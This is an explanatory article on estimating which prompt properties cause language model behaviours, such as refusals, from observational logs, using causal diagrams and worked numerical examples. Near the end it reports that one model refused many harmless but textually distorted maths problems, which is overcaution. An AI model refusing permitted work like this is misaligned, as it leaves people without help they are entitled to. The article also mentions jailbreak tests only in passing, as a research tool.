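# Finding Which Properties of a Prompt Cause a Language Model's Behaviour: Causal Inference from Observational Data

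## What it means to ask which part of a prompt caused a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. Companies that run these models and researchers who study them often have large records of prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, along with the responses. They want to learn from these records which properties of a prompt cause a behaviour, such as a refusal or a factual error. To answer this causal question, they need to know how the behaviour would change if somebody changed the property. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, including the common case where nobody ran an experiment and the analyst has only observational data, meaning prompts and responses as they occurred.

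### The model, the property and the behaviour

A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a fixed computation uses the text so far to score every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates the computation from the chance by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, and the prompt and the random numbers together determine the whole response. Because the random numbers differ from run to run, a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so each prompt has a probability of refusal.

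Here, a property is the feature of the input whose effect we want to know (statisticians call it the treatment). A behaviour, or outcome, is a measured feature of the response. Both usually belong to a text as a whole. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) gives the example of all prompts that ask a model to write in a politically progressive tone, which greatly raise the probability of progressive text. The raw variables are tokens, but many different token sequences can share a property or behaviour, so a person, a word list or a classifier has to decide which texts have it.

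In this example, which uses invented data, an operator has a log of 10,000 prompts, each with one response, and wants to know whether polite wording makes the model refuse more or less often. The property T is 1 if the prompt is worded politely and 0 otherwise. The behaviour Y is 1 if the model declines to help and 0 otherwise. The log also records Z, whether the prompt makes a sensitive request, such as one about drug doses or dangerous chemicals. "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" and "Could you please tell me which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? Thank you." make the same sensitive request, but only the second has T=1.

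### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Each prompt in the log has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the behaviour the model would show if the wording were polite, and Y(0) is the behaviour it would show otherwise. For a prompt that included "please", the log records Y(1) but not Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same unit, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field).

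Analysts therefore mostly aim at an average. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a stated set of prompts. In the example it is the refusal rate the operator would see if all 10,000 prompts were polite, minus the rate if none were. The words "stated set" matter. Politeness might lower refusals among sensitive requests and do nothing for requests about cooking, in which case the average over sensitive prompts (a conditional average effect) differs from the average over the log. The definition also leaves open what "the same prompt, but polite" means, since one can change the wording alone (an isolated effect) or let in everything that usually comes with politeness in real text (a natural effect).

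The simplest estimate of the effect of politeness on refusal is the refusal rate of the polite prompts minus that of the impolite ones. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) calls this the naive estimator. It compares different prompts, written by different people about different things, and it is biased whenever some other feature influences both the wording and the refusal.

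### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram lists the variables and draws an arrow from one to another where the first may directly affect the second. For the example it could look like this, with two further variables that the operator might record:

```
sensitive request (Z)  →  polite wording (T)
sensitive request (Z)  →  refusal (Y)
polite wording (T)     →  refusal (Y)
polite wording (T)     →  prompt length  →  refusal (Y)
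polite wording (T)     →  review file  ←  refusal (Y)
```

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger assumption than drawing one. As Feder and colleagues point out, a missing arrow means there is no effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect, which may be zero.

If people word sensitive requests more politely, and the model refuses sensitive requests more often, then it will refuse polite prompts more often even if politeness has no effect. The sensitivity of the request is a confounder because it is associated with the property (politeness), is not caused by it, and affects the behaviour (refusal).

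Polite phrases make a prompt longer. If the model responds differently to longer prompts, length is a mediator, meaning that politeness changes it and it in turn changes the behaviour. Comparing only prompts of equal length removes this part of politeness's effect from the estimate. Whether an analyst should do so depends on whether they want the total effect of politeness or only the part that doesn't come from length.

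Whether a prompt is in the review file is a collider, a variable that two others affect. Suppose the operator's staff store only impolite prompts and prompts that the model refused. An analyst who looks only at the file will then find that every polite prompt was refused, even if politeness has no effect on refusal. The analyst therefore wants to hold confounders constant but not colliders. The two can look identical in a spreadsheet, so the analyst has to know which variables affect which to tell them apart.

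Those directions come from knowledge of how the data arose. Keith and colleagues note that time order helps, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. A response comes after its prompt, so there can be no arrow from refusal to wording in the opening message of a conversation. But in a follow-up message, the user may well have changed tone because the model had just refused.

Diagrams also give a precise meaning to "setting" a property. P(Y | T=1) is the probability of refusal among prompts that happened to be polite, while P(Y | do(T=1)) is the probability of refusal if someone made the prompts polite. In the diagram, the "do" deletes every arrow that points into T, including the one from Z, so the sensitivity of the request no longer affects the wording. Potential outcomes and diagrams were developed as separate frameworks, but Keith and colleagues describe them as complementary,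 with diagrams used mainly to reason about which variables matter and potential outcomes to estimate how large an effect is.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Statements about prompts and behaviour differ in how much they claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about research on the inner workings of language models, sort such statements with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known as the causal ladder. Their own worked example is refusal too, though mostly with changes to the model's internal state. Applied to prompts, the scheme looks like this:

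| Claim | Question in the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the model refuse polite prompts more often than others? | Prompts and responses as logged |
| Intervention | Would the refusal rate change if somebody made the prompts polite? | Responses to prompts whose wording somebody set on purpose |
| Counterfactual | The model refused this prompt on this run. Would it have answered a polite version? | A structural model that states what stays fixed between the real run and the imagined one |

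Joshi and colleagues' rule for the ladder is that evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. A correlation between politeness and refusal is equally consistent with politeness causing refusal and with a confounder causing both. They list three kinds of evidence for intervention claims about prompts: minimal pairs (two prompts that differ in a single respect), other deliberate changes to the prompt, and jailbreak tests, which try wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards.

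Logged prompts provide evidence only of association. To draw a claim about intervention from them, one has to add assumptions from outside the data, for example that the log records every confounder. Feder and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, one can write the mean of Y(1) entirely in quantities that the log contains. The ladder and the observational methods are therefore compatible, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions, and one cannot check all of them using the log.

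Counterfactual claims are harder still. Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded prompt on 40% of runs and its polite version on 30%, and that a single random number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome of each run. Under one possible mechanism, the model refuses the plain version when the number is below 0.4 and the polite version when it is below 0.3. Polite wording would then have led to an answer on a quarter of the runs where the model refused the plain version, those with numbers between 0.3 and 0.4. Under another mechanism, the model refuses the plain version when the number is below 0.4 and the polite version when it is above 0.7, so polite wording would have led to an answer on all of those runs. Both mechanisms give refusal rates of 40% and 30%, and therefore an average effect of minus 10 percentage points, so no number of separate test runs can distinguish them.

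Ravfogel and colleagues state that observational and interventional data do not generally determine counterfactuals, so one must first specify exactly how the random draw works. Their Gumbel formulation is one such specification. They defend it partly by precedent in research on human choice and acknowledge that others are possible. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the formulation to generating student writing, records the random numbers from the original run, changes the model's input, and reuses the same numbers with the new scores. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) also reuses the random numbers from the original generation. If a response were a single choice between refusing and answering, the Gumbel formulation would reproduce the mechanism in which one in four refused runs changes. Ordinary logs do not contain the random numbers, but Ravfogel and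 colleagues give an algorithm that infers plausible values from an observed text.

The average effect is enough for most purposes, and it does not depend on which mechanism holds. But "the model refused Anna because she was rude" is a counterfactual claim about one run, which an average over 10,000 prompts does not establish.

Researchers often word their results more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as claiming a higher rung than the method reached. This was a pilot study with an informal sample, and language models did most of the annotation. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the underlying findings are unreliable.

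### Where the methods come from

Social scientists studied how texts affect readers long before researchers studied how prompts affect chatbots. Feder and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment on whether appeals to civic duty raise voter turnout, and a 2016 study by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer that searched candidates' biographies for features that affected voters' evaluations. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) identified a difficulty that researchers still face. An experimenter can usually randomise only whole texts but wants to know the effect of a single property, and every text has several. An ordinary A/B test avoids this problem because it only establishes which of two texts does better, not why.

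Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, studied data in which nothing was randomised. One of their questions was whether a politely written consumer complaint gets a faster response. Their diagram runs from writer to text to reader to outcome. The writer intends to be polite or not, and the text carries that intention along with a topic, a mood and a length. A company employee reads the complaint, forms an impression of its politeness and other properties, and acts on that impression. They define the effect as what would change if writers were told to write politely. They can recover it from readers' perceptions only if readers perceive the politeness that writers intended.

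*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) reanalysed these complaints with a different estimator. The naive comparison suggested that politeness lowers the chance of a response within 15 days, but the estimates that adjusted for the text suggested that politeness raises it. Nobody knows the true effect for these complaints, and the paper supports the positive sign partly on the grounds that it matches intuition. Still, the reversal shows that the choice of method can change the sign of the estimated effect.

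The same question applies if we replace the employee with a language model. Feder and colleagues treat explaining a model's prediction as a causal problem of this kind. A model is a program, so anyone with access to it can run it again on a changed text, which is a large advantage. But it can be hard to write a text that lacks the property and is otherwise the same. Someone who has only the log, or no access to the version of the model that produced it, cannot rerun the model at all.

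*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same structure as the complaints study. The treatment is the wording of an instruction, and the outcome is the model's performance on a task. Performance varied substantially from query to query even when the instruction stayed the same, so the method has to account for query difficulty before attributing any difference in performance to the wording. Difficulty plays the same role here as the sensitive request in the refusal example. In a study of how prompts affect responses, text is both the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) describes text-based causal inference as an emerging area, where much of the existing work uses text for adjustment or as a mediator and fewer studies treat it as the outcome.

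### Neighbouring questions about components and training data

"Why did the model refuse?" can also be a question about the model's internal components or its training. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to internal components and to training data. Component attribution looks for the neurons, layers or subnetworks that contribute to an output, often by disturbing them and watching what changes. Data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped the behaviour, most directly by removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three share most of their techniques. They still answer different questions. An engineer might find an internal direction that switches refusal on and off and still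 not know whether polite wording moves the model along it. A complete list of the training conversations that taught the model to refuse would not answer the operator's question about politeness either.

Attribution to input features comes closest to the question about properties, but it usually scores each token of a single prompt for its influence on a single output. Politeness may be spread across a "please", a conditional verb and a closing thanks, and Joshi and colleagues note that SHAP, a widely used scoring method, distributes credit arbitrarily among features that occur together. A high score for "please" in one prompt is evidence about that word in that prompt, while the operator wants to know how politeness affects the model's behaviour across the log.

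## Why correlations in natural prompts do not show causes

Properties of natural text tend to occur together because the same writer, topic and purpose shape a message's tone, length, vocabulary and format. Someone asking about drug doses for a sick parent may write politely, explain the situation at length and use medical terms, while someone converting units may type four words. Language models also respond to many of these properties. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) cites one experiment in which the order of the worked examples in a prompt changed accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and another in which minor formatting choices caused large swings. An analyst who sorts prompts into two groups by one property therefore also sorts them by others that affect the response, and the difference in average behaviour between the groups mixes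 the effects of all of them.

### What the observed difference contains

Potential outcomes make the mixture explicit. The log records Y(1) for the polite prompts and Y(0) for the rest, so the observed difference in refusal rates is E[Y(1) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0]. Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | T=1], the refusal rate the polite prompts would have had if their writers had been less polite. This gives

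E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0]).

The first term on the right is the effect of politeness on the polite prompts. The term in brackets is the baseline difference, which is the gap in refusals there would be between the two groups even if no prompt were polite. If a coin toss had decided the wording of each prompt, the baseline difference would be zero on average. In a log it can take any value, and it cannot be measured directly because nobody observed the polite prompts without their polite wording.

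In the example, suppose the operator's 10,000 prompts divide as follows, and the model refuses prompts in each group at the rate in the last column, regardless of wording.

| Request | Polite | Not polite | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,600 | 400 | 40% |
| Ordinary | 2,400 | 5,600 | 2% |

The model refuses 640 of the polite sensitive prompts and 48 of the polite ordinary ones, or 688 out of 4,000 (17.2%). Among the prompts that are not polite, it refuses 160 sensitive and 112 ordinary ones, or 272 out of 6,000 (4.5%). The true effect of politeness is zero, so the whole gap of 12.7 percentage points is baseline difference. Sensitive requests make up 40% of the polite prompts and 6.7% of the others, a difference of 33.3 points, and a sensitive request raises the refusal rate by 38 points. Multiplying 33.3% by 38 points gives the 12.7-point gap.

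Confounding can also hide a real effect or reverse its sign. The next table uses the same prompts and changes only the effect of politeness on the model.

| What polite wording does | Refusals, polite | Refusals, not polite | Observed difference | Effect on the polite prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2% | 4.5% | +12.7 points | 0 |
| Cuts refusals of sensitive requests from 40% to 8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | −0.1 points | −12.8 points |
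| Cuts them from 40% to 30%, and those of ordinary requests from 2% to 1% | 12.6% | 4.5% | +8.1 points | −4.6 points |

In the second row, an operator would conclude that wording hardly matters, although it prevents four in five refusals of sensitive requests. In the third row, politeness lowers refusals for both kinds of request but appears to raise them overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the whole data differs from the relationship in its parts. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) gives its variants separate names. The third row is an association reversal, and the first is Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the total but in none of the subgroups. The third row also shows that the effect on the polite prompts can differ from the average effect over the whole log, which is −2.8 points in that row.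 The two differ because sensitive requests are rarer in the whole log than among the polite prompts.

Something like the hidden case occurs in real data. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) correlates features of a model's written reasoning, such as its length, with whether the answer is right. For Claude 3.7, there was no significant correlation across all of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but there was one among the questions graded as hard for graduates. One subgroup out of several could stand out by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the arithmetic above.

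### Task difficulty as a common cause

When the behaviour is getting an answer right or wrong, the difficulty of the task is an obvious confounder. Okita (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators*, considers whether using a particular mathematical concept helps a model solve a problem. On a hard problem the model is less likely to use the concept and less likely to answer correctly. Suppose an analyst collects many problems and regresses correctness on use of the concept. Okita writes the resulting coefficient as

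estimated effect = true effect + [Cov(m, D) / Var(m)] × ∂E[p]/∂D,

where m is the model's mastery of the concept, D is the difficulty of the problem and p is the probability of a correct answer. The covariance is negative because mastery falls as difficulty rises, and the last factor is negative because correctness falls too. Their product is positive, so the regression overstates how much the concept helps.

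The same formula applies to the refusal example, with politeness as m, sensitivity as D and refusal as p. The covariance of politeness and sensitivity is 0.08 and the variance of politeness is 0.24, so their ratio is one third, and one third of 38 points is again 12.7. The formula is exact when the confounder acts linearly and the property has the same effect at every level of the confounder.

Okita derives this bias but does not measure its size. Okita tries to avoid it by setting the concept on purpose, adding an instruction to "assume mastery" of it. On 67 problems, this raised the rate of correct answers by 21.9 percentage points for the best concept on each problem and by 3.9 points for an unrelated one. The best concept was the one that scored highest among 3 to 15 candidates, each tried only ten times, so part of its lead is probably luck.

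The difficulty of a task can also make a property of the prompt look harmful. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that all the models it analysed generally failed more often on mathematical problems with longer statements. The problems were well within the models' limits on input length, so those limits don't explain the failures. Length itself might cause failures, or longer statements might describe harder problems. Either would produce the same correlation, but shortening the statements would help only in the first case.

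### An observational study of prompt edits

Gong and Wen analysed prompts that nobody had varied for their study. The prompts came from the logs of three prompt optimizers, programs that revise an instruction step by step in search of a higher score. The optimizers were run with five language models on 11 benchmarks, and Gong and Wen looked for the kinds of edit that went with better scores. Their main analysis uses 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts. GPT-4o, also one of the five models, rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including clarity, politeness and "extraneous load" (redundant or irrelevant information). The treatment is an edit that raises a feature's rating, and the outcome is the change in accuracy. Gong and Wen then weighted the pairs, a form of statistical adjustment, to make edits that did and did not raise the rating comparable in the length of the earlier prompt,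 the dataset, the model and a few other recorded circumstances.

Of 60 tests, 11 reached the usual threshold for significance, where chance alone would produce about three. Two remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both in sequential reasoning tasks such as joining the last letters of a list of words. Edits that added extraneous load were associated with 6.0 points lower accuracy, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning with 6.2 points higher accuracy. A separate search for inserted phrases found that "make sure to" instructions were associated with 10.3 points lower accuracy in mathematics, and requests for brevity or simplicity with 8.3 points lower accuracy in logic.

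The abstract says that some of these edits "improve" reasoning, but the body of the paper calls the results adjusted associations, which is as much as the design supports. Gong and Wen point out that optimizers tend to insert extra instructions after a prompt has failed, so an edit may be a sign that the prompt was already performing poorly. They also note that optimizers change several things at once. In 24% of the pairs, phrases asking for step-by-step reasoning appeared together with "make sure to" instructions, and weighting on the earlier prompt does not separate their effects.

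The weighting moved the estimates by 1.8 points on average, which Gong and Wen take as confirmation that the unadjusted comparisons were biased. About half of the estimates in their main table are no larger than 1.8 points. The shift also reflects only the circumstances they recorded, so it doesn't show how large the bias from unrecorded circumstances could be.

The individual findings also have weaknesses. Gong and Wen use word count as a stand-in for extraneous load, but its association with accuracy reverses on sequential tasks, where longer prompts went with accuracy 9.7 points higher. They describe the sequential group as a single dataset in one place and as at least two in another. The mathematics result comes mainly from one benchmark, MultiArith. These associations are best read as a list of edits worth testing in an experiment, which Gong and Wen propose as a follow-up.

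### Would more data or more controls help?

Collecting more prompts from the same users makes the estimate of a correlation more precise, but it does not bring the estimate closer to the causal effect. In the refusal example, the true effect is zero. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 11.4 to 13.9 points. With a million, it would run from about 12.5 to 12.8, making the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

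Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, prove a similar result for datasets that people compile. In their model, a collector draws examples from an unbiased source in which half of the texts containing the word "amazing" are positive. Whenever the collector meets a negative one, they throw it out with probability r and draw again. The share of positive texts among those with the word then tends to 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, the share is two thirds, however many examples the collector gathers. A larger sample only makes the deviation from one half easier to detect. (Here the bias comes from selection into the dataset and not from a confounder, but sample size is no remedy for either.)

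Gardner and colleagues argue that adding more annotators averages out their individual quirks if those quirks are unrelated, but doesn't remove biases that all the annotators share. By the same reasoning, pooling logs from several services can help an operator separate the effects of politeness and topic if polite users ask about different things on each service. It helps little if users everywhere are more polite when they ask for something delicate.

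A common next step is to compare prompts of the same length and topic, and perhaps with a few other features in common. This removes the bias if those features fully capture the confounder, but it can leave much of the bias if they capture it only roughly. Suppose the operator has no record of which requests are sensitive and uses an automatic flag instead. The flag catches 80% of sensitive prompts and wrongly marks 10% of ordinary ones, regardless of wording. Among flagged prompts, the refusal rate is 18.2 percentage points higher for polite prompts than for others. Among unflagged prompts, the gap is 4.3 points. The average gap over the log is 7.6 points, so adjusting for a fairly good flag removes only about 40% of the bias.

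A confounder may also lie outside the text, and adjusting for some genuine confounders but not others can make an estimate worse. Feder and colleagues imagine trying to find out whether displaying a female icon on an online forum reduces the "likes" a post gets. Users with that icon may write more often about topics that are less popular on the forum, which makes the icon appear to reduce likes. But if the default icon is male and only experienced users change it, posts with the female icon come disproportionately from experienced users, whose posts get more likes. An analyst who adjusted for topic but didn't know about experience would remove only one of these two opposing biases, and the estimate could end up further from the truth.

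### When a correlation is enough

Many uses of a log require no causal claim. The operator can use polite wording to forecast tomorrow's refusals, or to decide which incoming prompts a human should look at first, because it correlates with sensitive requests. Feder and colleagues accept that any correlation can be used for accurate prediction, provided the new data resemble the old.

The proviso fails when circumstances change. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads medical records from several hospitals and learns to rely on formatting marks, because some hospitals see more of the disease and also format their records in a particular way. Its accuracy drops at a new hospital. The proviso also fails when somebody acts on the prediction. Suppose the operator in the first version of the example, where politeness has no effect, installs a feature that rewords every prompt politely.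 A forecast based on the log would put the refusal rate at 17.2%, but the actual rate would stay at 9.6% because the requests are the same.

Choosing a prompt is an action of this kind. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* notes that if a prompt is tried mostly on easy queries, its record will overstate how good it is, and a program that picks prompts by their record will then favour it on hard queries too. To test this, the paper took out the part of its method that tries to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the query, put an ordinary predictive model in its place, and kept everything else the same. Performance fell substantially, most of all on hard queries. The test covered only one method on three benchmarks, but this is the failure we would expect if the records were confounded.

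### Which features count as spurious

Researchers who build text classifiers have argued over a closely related question, which is when a correlation between a word and the correct label should be called "spurious". Gardner and colleagues argue that every such correlation is spurious, because language understanding should be treated as a competency problem. They define this as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. For example, "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and judges the whole text. Gardner and colleagues grant that the correlation is still useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately.

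Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this groups very different correlations together. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He calls a feature informative if the label's distribution differs with and without it, and calls the label invariant to a feature if changing that feature would never change the label.

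A toy grammar shows that correlation and causal effect can each occur without the other. Eisenstein uses a number α to control how often pizza occurs with praise and sushi with complaint. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences and 20% of the sushi sentences are positive, although swapping one food for the other never changes the sentiment. A word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences have the form "was great" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Now "great" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences, yet changing either word flips the sentiment. The average effect of "great" is also zero here, because it makes the sentiment positive after "was" and negative after "wasn't". The lack of correlation therefore matches the average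 effect but is badly misleading about any single sentence.

Eisenstein concludes that statistics cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features more finely, by how likely replacing a feature is to change the label (its necessity) and how likely adding it is to produce the label (its sufficiency). The film title "Titanic" scores zero on both for the sentiment of a review. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it, but only together with other features.

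It is hard to test whether a model relies on a feature of the second kind, because the tester must also vary the surrounding words. Joshi, Pan and He tested whether a model wrongly judges that one sentence implies another just because the two share most of their words. RoBERTa-large correctly rejected the implication for 56.2% of such pairs in one test set and 93.6% in another. The first set contained constructions, such as certain passives, that were rare in the model's training data, so the model's low score on that set may be due to those constructions as much as to the shared words.

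These papers all define spuriousness by the correct label, whereas the operator wants to know about the model's behaviour. A feature that is irrelevant to the correct label can still cause the behaviour. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs and found that words correlated with a label in the training data raised the predicted probability of that label by up to 14.7 points on average, compared with words that were not. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural. Still, if a model has learned from its training data to associate "Titanic" with praise, adding that title to a review changes the model's output. Similarly, polite wording doesn't affect whether a request about cleaning products is dangerous, but it may affect how the model responds.

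## What it means to change one property of a text

"The effect of politeness on refusal" can refer to several quantities, which can differ in size and even in sign. In one version of the example, polite wording lowers refusals by 10 points for sensitive requests and by 1 point for ordinary ones, yet the model refuses polite prompts more often overall. To define the effect, we have to decide what happens to the rest of the text when the wording changes, and which prompts to average over.

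### Isolated and natural effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text X into the property of interest, a(X), which is 1 or 0, and everything else in the text, aᶜ(X). They define the isolated effect as

τ* = E[Y(1, aᶜ) − Y(0, aᶜ)], with aᶜ drawn from P*.

Y(1, aᶜ) is the outcome for a text that has the property and whose remaining content is aᶜ. P* is the target distribution, which gives how often each possible aᶜ occurs. Both terms use the same P*, so texts with and without the property do not differ in anything else on average. Lin and colleagues also average over the human readers they study. With a language model, we average over repeated runs instead.

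The natural effect lets the rest of the text vary with the property, as it does in real writing:

E[Y(1, aᶜ) | a = 1] − E[Y(0, aᶜ) | a = 0].

In the log, the natural effect of politeness is the observed difference in refusal rates, an increase of 8.1 percentage points. It needs no correction, provided the model receives only the prompt. If someone replaced a randomly chosen impolite prompt with a randomly chosen polite one, the chance of refusal would rise by 8.1 points, because polite prompts are more often about something sensitive.

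The natural effect is therefore useful for questions about whole texts, such as how refusals would change if a service gained more users who write like its polite ones. It poorly predicts the effect of rewording a text. In an example from Lin and colleagues, machine-generated texts that contain factual errors also tend to be inflammatory. The natural effect of the errors on readers includes part of the effect of the inflammatory language, so a platform cannot use it to decide which of the two to act on.

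### Averages over different prompts

The isolated effect still depends on P*, because politeness prevents more refusals among sensitive requests than among ordinary ones. The table gives the results for the same log.

| Quantity | Prompts | Effect on refusals | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effect | Polite prompts against the others, as written | +8.1 points | What changes when whole polite prompts replace whole impolite ones? |
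| Isolated effect, all prompts | 10,000 | −2.8 points | How would refusals differ if every prompt were polite rather than none? |
| Isolated effect, polite prompts | 4,000 | −4.6 points | What does the politeness already in the log achieve? |
| Isolated effect, other prompts | 6,000 | −1.6 points | What would rewording the remaining prompts achieve? |

If an operator installs a feature that rewords every prompt politely, it would change only the 6,000 prompts that were not already polite and prevent 96 refusals. Applying the average over all prompts to the whole log would give a forecast of 280, nearly three times the correct number. If the operator instead wants to shorten prompts by removing courtesies, the relevant average is the one over polite prompts, and the model would refuse 184 more of them.

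Lin and colleagues single out the averages over all texts and over texts with the property because both take P* from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to specify a distribution over text. But P* can also describe another setting, such as a health service where half of the requests are sensitive. The isolated effect of politeness there would be −5.5 points, if wording has the same effect on each kind of request as it does in the data.

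*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* compares the outcome under an intervention with the outcome under no intervention, rather than with a condition in which the property is absent. By that definition, making every prompt polite lowers the refusal rate by only about 1 percentage point, from 7.8% to 6.8%, because 4,000 prompts were already polite.

### Total and direct effects

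The total effect of a property includes every change that the property itself brings about. A direct effect leaves out the part that passes through a stated mediator. Suppose that, among sensitive requests, polite wording often makes a prompt longer, and that the model refuses long prompts less often:

| Wording | Refusals, short prompts | Refusals, long prompts | Share of prompts that are long | Refusals overall |
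|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43% | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| Polite | 38% | 28% | 80% | 30% |

The total effect of politeness on the refusal rate is −10 points. Comparing only prompts of the same length gives the direct effect, which is −5 points. The other −5 points come through length, because politeness raises the share of long prompts by 50 percentage points and the model refuses long prompts 10 points less often. An analyst who adjusts for length because it "also affects refusal" would report only half of the total effect. The total effect is the right one for an operator whose rewording feature lengthens prompts just as users do, while the direct effect is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the model responds to courtesy itself.

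*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The numbers can affect the model's answer through the correct result, 25, which makes that result a mediator. This is how the numbers should affect the answer, but they can also affect it in other ways, for example if the model has seen some numbers more often than others.

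To measure the total effect, Stolfo and colleagues replace the numbers at random, so 12 and 13 might become 40 and 7, which changes the correct result to 47. To measure the direct effect, they choose new numbers with the same result, such as 5 and 20. Both tests count how often the model's most probable answer changes. A perfect solver would change its answer almost every time in the total-effect test and never in the direct-effect test. They also measure the direct effect of the wording, by substituting a problem that uses the same arithmetic operation, and the combined effect of the wording and the operation, by substituting any problem.

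They tested thirteen language models of the GPT family, along with a few others, all of which are now old. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the total and direct effects of the numbers differed by only 5.2 percentage points, so it changed its answer almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. By a second measure, the relative change in the probability of the correct result, its total effect was about 1,000 times its direct effect, so the choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of effect. GPT-3 Davinci-003 did far better, with a reported difference of 84% for the numbers and 76% for the wording. But its direct effect rose from 0.17 on problems with two numbers to 0.87 on problems with three, where it changed its answer in 87% of the cases in which it should not have. The GPT-3 figures are approximate because OpenAI's interface limited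 what the researchers could measure.

Newer models solve most such problems. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that five recent models did exceptionally well on problems that required only straightforward arithmetic, but still made errors on problems that required thinking about the real situation. Later robustness studies therefore mostly use harder problems and measure accuracy. This changes what a good result looks like, because if a solver is always right, changing the problem has no total or direct effect on its accuracy.

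*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tests 18 models on altered versions of 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. Renaming the variables, even misleadingly, lowered accuracy by a few points. Changing the mathematical setting and the answer, while keeping the plan of the proof, lowered it much more, from 78.4% to 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.5% to 38.6% for o3. The renaming result is close to a direct effect of wording. The other result is harder to interpret because the rewriting changes the numbers, the relations between them and most of the algebra together, and may also make some problems harder.

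A similar problem affects GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 variants of 100 school problems with new names and numbers. The original paper reported lower accuracy on the variants for all 25 models tested, and took this as a sign that the models do not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the originals, and after adjusting for their size, the study found that the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. This does not prove that size was the whole explanation, but the new numbers clearly differed in size as well as familiarity. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), a small single-author study, reports a small drop in a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy fell from 97.9% to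 96.6% on 1,000 pairs from the same set.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the numbers and answers of competition problems and distorted only the text, for instance by reversing words or writing the problem around the edge of a rectangle. They told the models how to undo each distortion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the distorted prompts. A model that refuses cannot give the right answer, so refusal is a mediator, and the total effect of the distortion on accuracy includes it. Scoring only the prompts the model attempted would come closer to measuring its ability to solve distorted problems, but those problems might be easier than the ones it refused.

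### The writer's intention and the model's response

In the complaints study, Pryzant and colleagues write T for the politeness a writer intends and T̃ for the politeness a reader perceives. The effect of telling writers to be polite is

E[Y; do(T = 1)] − E[Y; do(T = 0)],

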